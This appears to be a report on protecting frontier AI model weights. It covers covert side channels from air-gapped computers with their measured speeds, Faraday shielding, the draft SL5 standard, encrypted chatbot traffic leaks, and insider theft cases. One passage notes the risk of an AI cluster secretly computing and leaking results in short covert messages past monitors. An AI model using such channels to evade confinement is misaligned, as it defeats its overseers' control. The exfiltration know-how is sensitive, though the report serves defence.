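Published speeds vary widely. Choi and colleagues list an earlier heat channel at one to eight bits an hour, while *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists an earlier radio channel called BitJabber at up to 300,000 bits per second. The radio channel introduced in *TEMPEST-LoRa* is slower than BitJabber but reaches much further. The table also includes results from *MAGNETO* (2018, magnetic fields), *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020, sound from power supplies) and *RAMBO* (2024, radio waves from memory chips).

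| Channel | Bits per second | Distance at that rate | Needed besides malware on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTER, Choi and colleagues | 1 | Within sight | Administrator rights and an attached USB device |
| *MAGNETO* | 5 | 3 cm | A phone almost touching the computer |
| *POWER-SUPPLaY* | 50 | 1 m | A microphone, such as a phone's |
| COVID-bit, Guri | 1,000 | About 2 m | A phone or laptop with a small antenna |
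| *RAMBO* | 1,000 | 3 m | A radio receiver |
| TEMPEST-LoRa, Sun and colleagues | About 21,000 | 40 m | A radio receiver, and a video cable on the computer |
| LaserShark, Kühnapfel and colleagues | 100,000 | 25 m | System privileges and a direct view of a status light |
| BitJabber, as listed by Sun and colleagues | 100,000 to 300,000 | Under 3 m | A radio receiver |

The highest speed and the longest range in a paper's summary often come from different tests. *POWER-SUPPLaY* concludes that data can reach a phone 2.5 metres away at up to 50 bits per second. But in its measurements at that speed, one bit in ten was wrong at just one metre, and the best result at six metres was 5 bits per second. Sun and colleagues reached 87.5 metres outdoors, but only with a setting that carries about 1,160 bits per second.

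Results also depend on the computer. At 1,000 bits per second, between 0.8% and 1.8% of the bits from Guri's three desktop computers arrived wrong. Signals from two of the desktops could be received at two metres, but the third's had almost vanished at 60 centimetres. He tested his laptop only up to 100 bits per second. Errors matter because a key with a single wrong bit normally won't work. An attacker can add bits for error checking, but this slows the transfer, as SecurityWeek's *LF Electromagnetic Radiation Used for Stealthy Data Theft From Air-Gapped Systems* points out.

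### Weights compared with keys

The next table gives the transfer times for a one-terabyte weight file and a 4,096-bit encryption key at these speeds, again assuming a steady rate and no errors.

| Bits per second | One-terabyte weight file | 4,096-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 years | 68 minutes |
| 50 | 5,000 years | 82 seconds |
| 1,000 | 250 years | 4 seconds |
| 21,000 | 12 years | 0.2 seconds |
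| 100,000 | 2.5 years | 0.04 seconds |
| 300,000 | 10 months | 0.01 seconds |

Covert channels are a poor way to steal the weights of a frontier model. Even at the fastest rate, someone would have to keep a receiver within three metres of the infected machine for ten months without anybody finding it or the malware. Moving the weights in one month would take about 3 million bits per second, ten times BitJabber's top speed.

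This conclusion depends on the size of the file. A model with 10 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 10 gigabytes. BitJabber could transmit that in about three days at its top speed, but at COVID-bit's speed it would still take two and a half years. Short research secrets would leak far faster. Guri calculated that a 10-kilobyte file, or a few pages of text, would take 80 seconds at 1,000 bits per second.

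Keys and passwords are the most exposed data. The 4,096-bit key in the table is a long type that often protects other keys. The key that encrypts a weight file would more likely have 256 bits, and COVID-bit could send it in about a quarter of a second. Even the channel described in *MAGNETO*, which has a range of a few centimetres, could in principle leak such a key in under a minute. *MAGNETO* concludes that the channel suits only small items such as keys and passwords.

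A stolen key, however, is useful only to someone who can also get the encrypted model file, for example from a stolen backup disk. If every copy is in the isolated room, the key is useless from outside, as is a password that works only at a terminal in that room. The owner can replace a key after discovering the theft, but this doesn't help if the thief has already copied the file that the old key opens. A leaked key is therefore a greater risk to a company that stores encrypted copies of its weights in several places than to one that keeps them all behind the air gap.

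*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a device to monitor the data links of an AI cluster, reaches a similar conclusion about signals hidden in permitted traffic. It argues that stopping every bit is "likely futile", and that the remaining danger is a cluster that does secret computation and signals the result in a very short message, rather than bulk theft. Such messages matter for confining an AI as well as for preventing theft.

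### From desktop computers to data halls

Most of these experiments used desktops, laptops and other small devices, but companies run large models on racks of servers. Guri tested COVID-bit on three desktops, a laptop and a Raspberry Pi (a computer the size of a credit card), but not on a server.

*POWER-SUPPLaY* did include a server, made by IBM. With a phone 20 centimetres away, the server's signal was 10 to 20 decibels above the background noise, compared with 30 to 35 decibels for the two desktops with the clearest signals. Every ten decibels is a tenfold difference in power. The later tests of speed and distance used computers with strong signals and left out the server. A faint sound would be even harder to pick out in a data hall full of cooling fans.

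Results for magnetic signals may carry over better to servers. *ODINI* (2018) included a server as well as desktops, and estimated that they could send 30 to 300 bits per second, depending on the distance, at up to 1.5 metres. These are theoretical maximums, and actual rates are usually lower.

Data halls also contain many network switches with blinking lights. *xLED* (2017) reports leak rates of 10 to 1,000 bits per second for each light on a switch or router. But a camera or light sensor needs a view of the light, so in a hall without windows it would have to be inside.

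The effect of a heavy workload on the signal is harder to predict. In Guri's tests, playing a video or running calculations made no measurable difference on a desktop with many processor cores, because the malware could use cores that the other programs left free. When he ran random work to disrupt the signal, it fell from 37 decibels to 1.5. A busy AI server could resemble either case. Running the malware inside a virtual machine, a software-simulated computer common in data centres, weakened the signal by 2 to 8 decibels but did not remove it.

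Researchers in the field have raised the same doubt. Yu, Fu and colleagues, a team led from Clemson University in the US, wrote that ideal radio conditions and a stationary layout made earlier attacks using memory chips "less convincing".

An attacker would therefore probably get lower speeds in a data hall than the desktop figures suggest. Lower speeds would make the weights even safer but would do little to protect a key. At a hundredth of COVID-bit's speed, leaking a 4,096-bit key would still take only seven minutes.

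### How serious is the threat?

Many of the researchers use their results to warn against relying on an air gap alone. Guri concluded that isolated networks are "not hermetically protected", and Kühnapfel and colleagues called covert channels "a real threat in practice". Their warning is persuasive because the data never passes through the network, so tools that inspect network traffic will not detect it and a cap on network output will not slow it down. A company that relies on its air gap to stop every leak may not check for leaks at all.

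One argument for treating the threat as minor is that an attacker who has planted malware on an isolated server and put a receiver two metres away has already got past most of the defences. Someone that close may also be able to copy the whole weight file onto a portable drive. Every toolkit that ESET reviewed used USB drives to cross the air gap.

Researchers are often sceptical of earlier channels. Kühnapfel and colleagues wrote that the practical utility of previous methods "often remains questionable" because they were slow, short-range or one-way. Sun and colleagues said that the need for bulky, specialised receivers close to the target had limited the real-world risk so far. Both teams had a reason to stress these limits, since each was introducing a channel meant to overcome them, but their criticisms fit the measurements.

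Which view is right for a company depends on its other defences. If employees can bring USB drives into the room, the company should fix that first. At a site that already searches people, bans drives and expects attacks by leading states, a covert channel might be one of the few ways left to get a key out. Covert channels therefore matter mostly near the top of RAND's scale, and even there they threaten keys much more than the weights of the largest models.

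### Countermeasures and their costs

To detect the malware on the computer itself, Guri suggested watching for programs that keep changing the processor's workload in suspicious ways. Many legitimate programs do this too, so false alarms would be common, and close monitoring slows the machine. Defenders can also run random work to drown out the signal, but this uses processing power. Holding the processor at a fixed speed wastes energy and only weakens the signal, which fell from 35 to 15 decibels as Guri lowered the speed from 4.8 to 1 gigahertz. Malware with enough control over the computer can also evade or disable software defences.

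A separate radio receiver that listens for unusual emissions avoids this last weakness, because the malware cannot tamper with it. But it costs money to buy and install, and it produces false alarms, since ordinary computers and screens constantly give off radio waves.

Jamming means transmitting noise to cover the signal. Many countries restrict or ban some jamming equipment, according to Guri. Sun and colleagues warned that jamming would disrupt Wi-Fi and the radios in medical devices. Every video cable they tested leaked a usable signal despite its metal shielding.

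Keeping receivers away is simpler. Organisations can ban phones and other recording devices near sensitive computers, or keep systems that hold secrets physically apart from those that do not, a practice known as red-black separation. Separation can be expensive because it takes up space. A ban on phones costs little, but it will not stop a dishonest employee from bringing one in, or keep out a receiver hidden inside other equipment.

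Some measures should be easier to adopt in a data hall than in an office. Kühnapfel and colleagues recommended opaque rooms to block their optical channel, and a data hall does not need windows. Guri noted that removing audio hardware leaves a computer unable to play sound, which would inconvenience an office worker but not affect a server. Choi and colleagues advised security teams to monitor changes in USB power and device status. Their USB channel can trigger notifications on the computer, change a phone's charging indicator or interrupt a mouse, so an attacker may have to wait until nobody is around.

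A more ambitious option is to put the computers in a Faraday cage. Guri considered this too costly and impractical on a large scale, and pointed to earlier experiments in which magnetic signals got through.

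## Would a Faraday cage stop the leaks?

A well-built Faraday cage would block the radio channels that researchers have measured, including the fastest ones. It would do little against low-frequency magnetic fields, and it can't stop data that leaves along a cable, in permitted network traffic or on a device that someone carries out.

### What a metal enclosure blocks

A radio wave consists of rapidly changing electric and magnetic fields. When it reaches a sheet of metal, it pushes the metal's free electrons back and forth, and their movement creates a second field that cancels most of the wave on the far side. The metal reflects most of the wave and turns most of the rest into heat. This happens whatever the wave is carrying, so a phone call and a hidden signal at the same frequency weaken by the same proportion.

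The metal needs to be thicker at lower frequencies. Engineers work this out from the skin depth, which is how far into the metal the field gets before it falls to about 37% of its strength at the surface:

skin depth = √(resistivity ÷ (π × frequency × permeability))

A metal's skin depth depends on its resistivity (how strongly it resists an electric current), its permeability (how strongly it responds to a magnetic field) and the frequency of the signal. At one gigahertz, close to mobile phone frequencies, the skin depth of copper is about two thousandths of a millimetre. A one-millimetre sheet is nearly 500 skin depths thick and blocks almost everything. At 50 hertz, the frequency of mains electricity in much of the world, the skin depth is about nine millimetres, and the same sheet makes little difference.

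Most real enclosures leak at their openings. A wire mesh works if its holes are much smaller than the wavelength, which is about 12 centimetres for common Wi-Fi. But a long gap around a door can let signals out even if it is very narrow. An ordinary wire through the wall is worse, because it picks up signals inside and carries them out. Power lines therefore need filters, while data can cross the wall on optical fibre, which doesn't conduct electricity.

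Shielding built into a new room typically weakens radio signals by 100 decibels or more, leaving at most one ten-billionth of their power. Shielding added to an existing room typically weakens them by about 60 decibels, leaving about one-millionth. In one of Guri's COVID-bit tests, the radio signal was 37 decibels above the background noise, so even 60 decibels of shielding should reduce it to below that noise.

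### Magnetic fields

Slowly changing magnetic fields are the main exception. *ODINI*, the Ben-Gurion University paper on magnetic signals, notes that a compass still works inside a Faraday cage. It calculates that a closed metal box with walls up to three millimetres thick would weaken magnetic fields below 50 hertz by at most five decibels, leaving at least about a third of their power.

The researchers also put a desktop computer in a Faraday cage, and a magnetic sensor one metre away detected its signal. The often-quoted range of 1.5 metres comes from another test, of how far a server's signal carried, and the paper does not mention a cage in that test. Like the other covert channels, this one needs malware on the computer and a receiver nearby.

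The measured speeds were very low. At one bit per second and a distance of one metre, the server's data arrived without errors, while one in ten of the desktop's bits was wrong. At 40 bits per second, between 20% and 30% of the bits were wrong at 20 centimetres. Even without errors, a one-terabyte weight file would take more than 6,000 years to send at that speed, although a 256-bit key would take about six seconds.

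*ODINI* notes that more sensitive sensors could pick up the signal from further away. But the field's strength falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth. A sensor a thousand times more sensitive would reach about ten times as far, or less if background noise masked the signal.

Keeping sensors away is therefore much easier than blocking the field. Rooms that block slow magnetic fields need several layers of special magnetic alloy and weigh several tons, and *ODINI* considers such shielding impractical outside special military or scientific uses. It recommends banning magnetic receivers near sensitive computers. That ban has to include phones, because they contain a magnetic sensor. *MAGNETO* found that a phone could still receive the signals in airplane mode or inside a case that blocks its radio. A phone in a shielded pouch would therefore still work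 as a receiver, but only within a few centimetres of the computer.

### How governments came to take leaks seriously

Governments began shielding equipment after they learned that outsiders could read what an ordinary machine was processing without installing malware on it. The main public account is *TEMPEST*, a declassified article from the US National Security Agency (NSA). According to *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009), Jeffrey Friedman wrote the article for an internal journal in 1972.

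During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted teleprinter messages with a machine from the Bell telephone company. A researcher testing one in a Bell laboratory noticed that an oscilloscope across the room showed a spike each time the machine advanced a step. He could use the spikes to read the message that the machine was encrypting.

Bell told the Army's Signal Corps, which doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a New York building across the street from a Signal Corps code centre, about 25 metres away, and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text the centre had been processing.

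Bell then suggested three remedies, which are still the basic ones: shielding against signals through the air, filters on power and signal lines, and masking, which hides the real signal among others. It built a modified machine with shielding and filters, but the Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and put some controls out of easy reach. Commanders were told instead to control an area around their equipment about 30 metres across.

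The problem was then largely forgotten until 1951, when the CIA found that it could read messages from the same type of machine about 400 metres down the signal line. Filters suppressed the signals on the lines fairly well but not the radio emissions. A new policy told code centres to control the ground for 60 metres in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once to mask the emissions, or obtain a waiver. NSA acknowledged that the 60-metre figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most sites could reasonably maintain, and nobody had shown that interception was impossible beyond it. Some emissions could travel 800 metres or more through the air, and others could follow power lines, telephone lines or water pipes even farther.

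Eavesdroppers could also record the sound of a keyboard, but they normally needed a microphone in the same room because a sheet of paper between the keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. Ordinary soundproofing tiles made eavesdropping easier by reducing echoes, which left a clearer recording. Because a measure against one kind of leak can make another worse, engineers have to test the finished room instead of assuming that each added layer helps.

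The public learned of this much later. RAND dates the first unclassified paper to 1985. In it, the Dutch researcher Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays*, a later University of Cambridge paper, says that a modified television set is enough to demonstrate the effect. Reading text from a modern high-resolution screen took special digital equipment, but prices had fallen enough for amateurs to afford it. Some flat screens were at least as vulnerable as older, bulkier ones.

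A data hall has few screens, but the offices where engineers work on the model have many. Shielding only the hall would leave those offices exposed.

### What the draft SL5 standard asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the draft standard for the highest security level, covers offices as well as data halls. It requires every computer on the protected network, and every place from which people use that network, to be inside a "Red Zone", an area built to rules adapted from those for US rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The Weight Enclaves, which contain the weights, have additional protection.

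| Possible way out | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Radio waves from equipment | Radio shielding around the Red Zone, and shielded racks for Weight Enclave systems that process the protected models |
| Wi-Fi and other wireless links | Wired equipment only |
| Power lines | Dedicated power conditioning, to stop anyone from inferring activity from the supply |
| Light | No windows, unless a safety code requires them; those must stay shut and have radio and optical shielding |
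| Sound | Walls, floor and ceiling that muffle sound to a set grade |
| Pipes, ducts and other services | No gap in the enclosure where they enter |
| Cables carrying Weight Enclave traffic out of the zone | Physical protection, such as hardened conduit and alarms |

The draft therefore treats a Faraday cage as one layer among many. It also requires guarded entrances and two authorised people present at all times, because none of the measures in the table would stop someone from walking out with a drive.

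Governments have built rooms like this for decades, but an AI data centre is much larger and hotter. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost of shielding one that draws hundreds of megawatts. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site drawing 300 megawatts has to bring that much power in through filters and get nearly 300 megawatts of heat out. Bell's wartime machine failed because of the same problem on a far smaller scale.

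Liquid cooling may help, because its pipes need only a few holes in the metal enclosure, smaller than the vents needed for air cooling. The pipes would still need careful treatment where they cross the shield, since the NSA listed water pipes among the conductors that can carry a signal away. Technicians would also have to open a shielded rack to replace a faulty part, and a worn or badly closed door could let signals out.

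The cost depends on choices that the draft lists in its appendix, *Open Questions*. They include whether shielded racks must meet the full NSA specification or a reduced one, and whether Weight Enclaves need their own rack, room or building. The draft also leaves open which TEMPEST zone should apply and how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several Red Zones share. A zone system takes into account how close an outsider can get to the equipment. A data centre on a large fenced site might therefore need less shielding than a city office, where an outsider could rent the room next door.

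Thiergart and colleagues also say that a company worried only about the theft of weights and keys could apply fewer of the building rules than one that also wants to prevent sabotage or protect its research methods. This makes sense for acoustic protection, for instance, because an overheard conversation can reveal a technique but not the weights.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

A public AI service has to send its answers over the internet, so some of its side channels are in traffic that a Faraday cage would have to let through. Encryption hides the words in an answer but usually not the amount of data or when each part is sent. Chatbot traffic reveals more because chatbots typically send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it, so that users don't have to wait for the whole text.

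In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could use these patterns to work out what a person was asking about. They had an AI write 100 versions of a question on one topic, the legality of money laundering. They put these questions, along with up to 11,716 unrelated ones, to each of 28 models, and trained software to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted data. On a standard accuracy score where 100% is perfect, the best result was above 98% for many models and lowest, at 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

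An eavesdropper looking for a rare topic needs a very low rate of false alarms, because unrelated conversations vastly outnumber relevant ones. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that the software could catch 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

The sample was too small to establish this. If the software gave one false alarm in every 10,000 unrelated conversations, a test with 11,716 of them would still have about a 31% chance of producing none. In real use, that rate would give the eavesdropper between five and twenty false alarms for every conversation caught. The projections were also unstable. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 100% to 4% when the software had to catch 10% of the relevant conversations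 instead of 5%. McDonald and Bar Or advised reading these figures conservatively. They also expected a determined eavesdropper to do better in some respects, by collecting more data or watching the same person over several conversations.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated attempts. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the technique outside research.

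OpenAI's defence, which Microsoft copied, adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of the answer. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) says that the company tested its own fix and no longer considers the attack a practical risk. The attack's accuracy score for one model fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but even a small drop matters a great deal when the topic is rare. For a model on which the attack scored 93.4% before any fix, only 2.3% of alarms were projected to be correct when the software tried to catch a tenth of the relevant conversations. Microsoft's conclusion is therefore plausible for mass surveillance, but less so for someone watching a single person they already suspect.

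McDonald and Bar Or found that none of the three defences they tested removed the leak completely, and each has a drawback. Sending the answer in larger pieces makes it appear less smoothly, while adding fake data typically doubles or triples the traffic. RAND's list for SL5 includes a stricter measure, constant inference time, which means the time a model takes must not vary with the request. Applied fully, this would make quick replies take as long as slow ones.

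Methods that speed a model up can create new leaks. In speculative decoding, a faster method guesses several words ahead and the main model checks the guesses. When the guesses are right, text arrives in larger bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reprints the summary of a study that tried to use these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. When the model's answers varied little, the researchers were right between 78% and 100% of the time, depending on the version of speculative decoding, but accuracy for one version fell to 24% when the answers varied more.

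These leaks threaten the privacy of a model's users but do not expose its weights. A company could prevent them all and still have the weight file stolen.

### What the chips reveal

Side channels on the chips themselves come closer to exposing a model's weights. *BarraCUDA* (2023) recovered the weights of neural networks running on two of Nvidia's Jetson devices, small computers for equipment such as robots and cameras. Earlier attacks on graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI models, had recovered only a network's architecture.

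Nobody has shown this works for a frontier model. Adnan Siraj Rakin, a researcher at Binghamton University, reviewed the field in April 2026 for the blog Computer Architecture Today. He concluded that no existing side channel could reliably recover the weights of models with billions of parameters, and that doing so directly might be impossible. He thought it more plausible that attackers would collect rough information, such as how many of the weights are zero, and use it to help train a model that behaves like the original. But this approach usually assumes the attacker has some of the original training data, which he said might be unrealistic.

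A model's architecture leaks more easily than its weights. Nanowerk (2026) describes a paper in which researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, and two partner institutions inferred the architecture of AI models at long range from the electromagnetic emissions of graphics processors. A Faraday cage should help against this attack, because the signal has to travel through the air to a receiver outside. Losing the architecture would be much less serious than losing the weights. RAND considered architecture harder to protect in any case, since it is a small amount of information that many engineers need to know.

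A Faraday cage doesn't stop another program on the same computer from eavesdropping. Customers of a cloud service often share hardware, and one customer's program can be used to gather information about another's by timing how quickly the shared memory responds. Rakin says researchers have used this kind of side channel to recover the architectures of many models. A developer can avoid the problem by not sharing the hardware. The draft SL5 standard allows only tested and signed code to run in a Weight Enclave.

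A Faraday cage also does not help against someone who can reach the hardware. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, is meant to protect the data even if the rest of the computer is under hostile control. But Thiergart and colleagues note that "commercial threat models exclude physical attacks", which means the makers do not promise protection against someone who opens the server and tampers with it or measures its signals directly. A company that rents servers in another firm's building has little way of knowing whether anyone has done this.

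The exclusion is reasonable for many customers, who mainly worry about hackers and other software on a rented machine. But it is a serious gap at SL5, where the attacker may have recruited a technician. The draft calls for tamper-resistant chips and encryption on the links between them. It lists as an open question whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, and says that makers need years to develop such features.

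### Why the experts disagree

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks, such as stolen passwords and software flaws, but held many different views on side channels. Their opinions varied most on methods that fall outside digital security, that academics rarely study or that only a few attackers use. Side channels fit at least one of these categories.

Experts may disagree partly because they are answering different questions. RAND reported that many people think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through a side channel, but added that an attacker could still steal a key that unlocks them. Experts could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same measurements, depending on whether they are thinking about the weights or the key.

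The experts also had to guess what states can do in secret. The history of TEMPEST gives some support to those who fear the worst. The US government had known about these leaks for about four decades before the first open paper appeared, so an outsider relying on published research in that period would have badly underestimated them. RAND also cites a CIA operation that used microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy to pick up the sounds of a cipher machine, the kind of interception from outside the room that NSA described as difficult.

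But these successes involved machines that processed a few characters a second, and the stolen messages were short. They are good evidence that a capable state could obtain a key, but very weak evidence that it could obtain a terabyte. Secret equipment may be far more sensitive than anything in a university laboratory, but to obtain a terabyte within three months it would have to collect data at about 25,000 times the magnetic channel's rate of 40 bits per second.

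Measurements from outside a working AI data hall, with and without shielding, would narrow the disagreement more than further tests on desktop computers. Until someone publishes them, companies have to decide whether to shield on poor evidence, and possibly early. RAND reserves its advanced side-channel defences for SL5, which most companies are years from attempting, but a data centre designed today may still be in use by then. If it is built without shielding, its owner may have to settle for the weaker protection that can be added later.

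## How large is the risk from people with access?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about side channels, but RAND called concern about insiders "an emerging point of consensus". The experts generally saw insiders as a significant source of risk and thought companies should work hard to reduce it. Their opinions varied widely on how easily different attackers could bribe, blackmail or plant an employee.

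Air gaps, Faraday cages and guarded doors don't protect against an engineer who maintains the model, because the engineer already has an account, a pass and perhaps the keys. Encryption doesn't help either if the job includes decrypting the weights. Customers and research partners who have received a copy of the weights pose the same problem without ever entering the building.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told Rodriguez and Harris that no chief executive of an AI company has 50 employees they could be 98% sure wouldn't steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, he said, giving them all full access would make a leak more likely than not:

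chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The same sum gives very different answers for other numbers of people and other levels of trust.

| People with full access | At least one would leak (each 98% trustworthy) | At least two would leak (each 98% trustworthy) | At least one would leak (each 99.9% trustworthy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 50 | 64% | 26% | 5% |
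| 200 | 98% | 91% | 18% |

Nevo chose 98% as an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. The calculation also assumes that each person decides independently, sets no time period and ignores the chance of catching a thief in the act. It is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows that the risk grows with each person given access, however trustworthy they are, which is why security engineers want to cut the number of people who have it.

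### Leaks by people who had received the weights

Neither of the two early leaks of model weights that RAND cited required breaking into the developer's computers. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access and accepted its terms. The only control on recipients was their promise not to share the files. About a week later, somebody posted the files on a public internet forum. The leak presumably began with someone Meta had approved, but nobody has publicly identified the person.

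In January 2024 an unfamiliar model appeared online, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of one of its early-access customers had leaked an older model. Mistral had marked the copy to make it traceable, which may help identify a leaker.

Both companies learned of the leaks when the files were already public. A spy would have kept the files secret, so a company might never discover a similar theft by a state. But Meta had deliberately sent LLaMA to many outsiders, and the largest version had 65 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of today's largest models. These leaks are weak evidence of how often employees steal weights that a company keeps to itself.

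### A conviction at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to trial evidence described in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material covered the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models, but none of the charges concerned a model's weights.

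While at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and later founded his own AI company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. According to the 2024 indictment, Google found the earlier uploads by reviewing his network records after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a company. The evidence had been in those records for more than a year, but apparently no one had had a reason to check them.

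In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the seven trade-secret convictions, which each carry up to ten years in prison. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

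Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The description helped Ding against the espionage charges, but if a disorganised thief could upload files for almost a year at one of the world's largest technology companies, a careful one might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Another case is still only an allegation. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its Grok models before resigning to take a job at OpenAI. xAI said it discovered the copying in a review of security logs.

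### A charge at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for listening devices found a recorder hidden behind a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company and a Saudi citizen, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. They have not charged him with theft or espionage.

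The FBI said that executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. Neither the FBI nor OpenAI had found evidence that anything leaked. OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

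Ordinary building security failed. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the criminal complaint alleges Alfozan had no authority to enter the room but was near it about half a dozen times in September. The room had no camera at the time. OpenAI installed one after finding the recorder, and the FBI says the camera filmed him returning on about 5 October to check behind the television. Forlini called this a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI restricted his access to its systems and parts of its offices while the FBI investigated, but the published accounts don't make clear whether it had done so before he returned.

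Alfozan's links to Saudi Arabia have been one issue in his bail hearings. In October Judge Alex Tse refused bail because he saw a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court. Prosecutors had cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the tickets for his family's flight to Saudi Arabia that month, CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reported.

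On 24 November Tse approved Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over.

Press accounts differ on why the judge granted bail. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* says he cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), says he saw no imminent flight risk. It adds that Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and that his trial is due to begin in January 2027. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that by 3 December prosecutors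 were asking the court to revoke the bond.

Whatever the court decides, a recorder in a meeting room threatens research secrets, not weights.

These cases are not enough to calculate a rate of insider theft, because nobody has published how many people at AI companies can copy the weights, and the public hears only about thefts that somebody detected and chose to report. No employee in these cases has been convicted of taking a closed model's weights. That is mildly reassuring about the past, but the weights are becoming more valuable, and a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

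### Recruitment, and the limits of security clearances

Nevo said that foreign intelligence services recruit employees by building a story that fits the person's existing beliefs, for instance that AI should be open to everyone. He thought companies were wrong to imagine a stranger offering an employee millions to betray everything they believe in. Recruiters may ask for harmless favours first and later threaten to reveal them. Some states threaten or jail relatives. A service with enough resources could also train its own candidate to apply for a job, though Nevo said that nobody outside really knows how common this is.

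One of his examples was Ana Montes, who passed US intelligence secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001, including the identities of undercover officers. She had openly criticised US policy in Central America while in a clerical job at the Justice Department. Cuban intelligence noticed and approached her, and she agreed to help because she shared its aims.

Montes went on to become an analyst with a security clearance, working on classified systems separate from the internet. The clearance process did not expose her spying. According to the FBI, she got around the isolation by memorising documents rather than carrying them out of the office, then typing up the details at home. A colleague reported his suspicions in 1996, but she admitted nothing when a security officer interviewed her. The FBI arrested her in 2001, and she pleaded guilty in 2002.

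Nobody can memorise a terabyte of model weights, so the Montes case is more relevant to protecting passwords and research ideas than to protecting weights. But government insiders have also copied files in bulk. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor with a top-secret clearance, copied a very large number of documents from the agency's classified networks and gave them to journalists. US prosecutors charged him, but he has lived in Russia since then and has never stood trial.

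### Fewer people, and never one alone

The most direct remedy is to give fewer people access. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access after the arrest at OpenAI. This should be easier for weights than for most secrets. RAND pointed out that many people use a model's weights but few need to read the whole file. A researcher can query the model or start a training run through an interface that returns results but has no function for copying the weights.

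Meta could have protected LLaMA this way by keeping the weights on its own servers. But outside researchers would then have had less freedom to examine and modify the models, and giving them that freedom was much of the reason for the release. The people who build and maintain an interface may also be able to get around it.

Two-person rules are meant for the few people who still have access. Under dual authorisation, a sensitive command runs only after two people approve it. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues recommends enforcing this technically, for example by splitting a secret so that neither person holds all of it. When the operation involves weights, at least one of the two must hold the highest level of clearance.

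In the table above, a group of 50 people who are each 98% trustworthy has a 64% chance of including at least one person willing to steal the weights, and a 26% chance of including at least two. The two-person rule should help more than these figures suggest, because the two would also have to find each other and be on duty together. Rotating the pairs makes that harder. The rule is weaker if the second person approves requests without checking them or can be deceived by the first.

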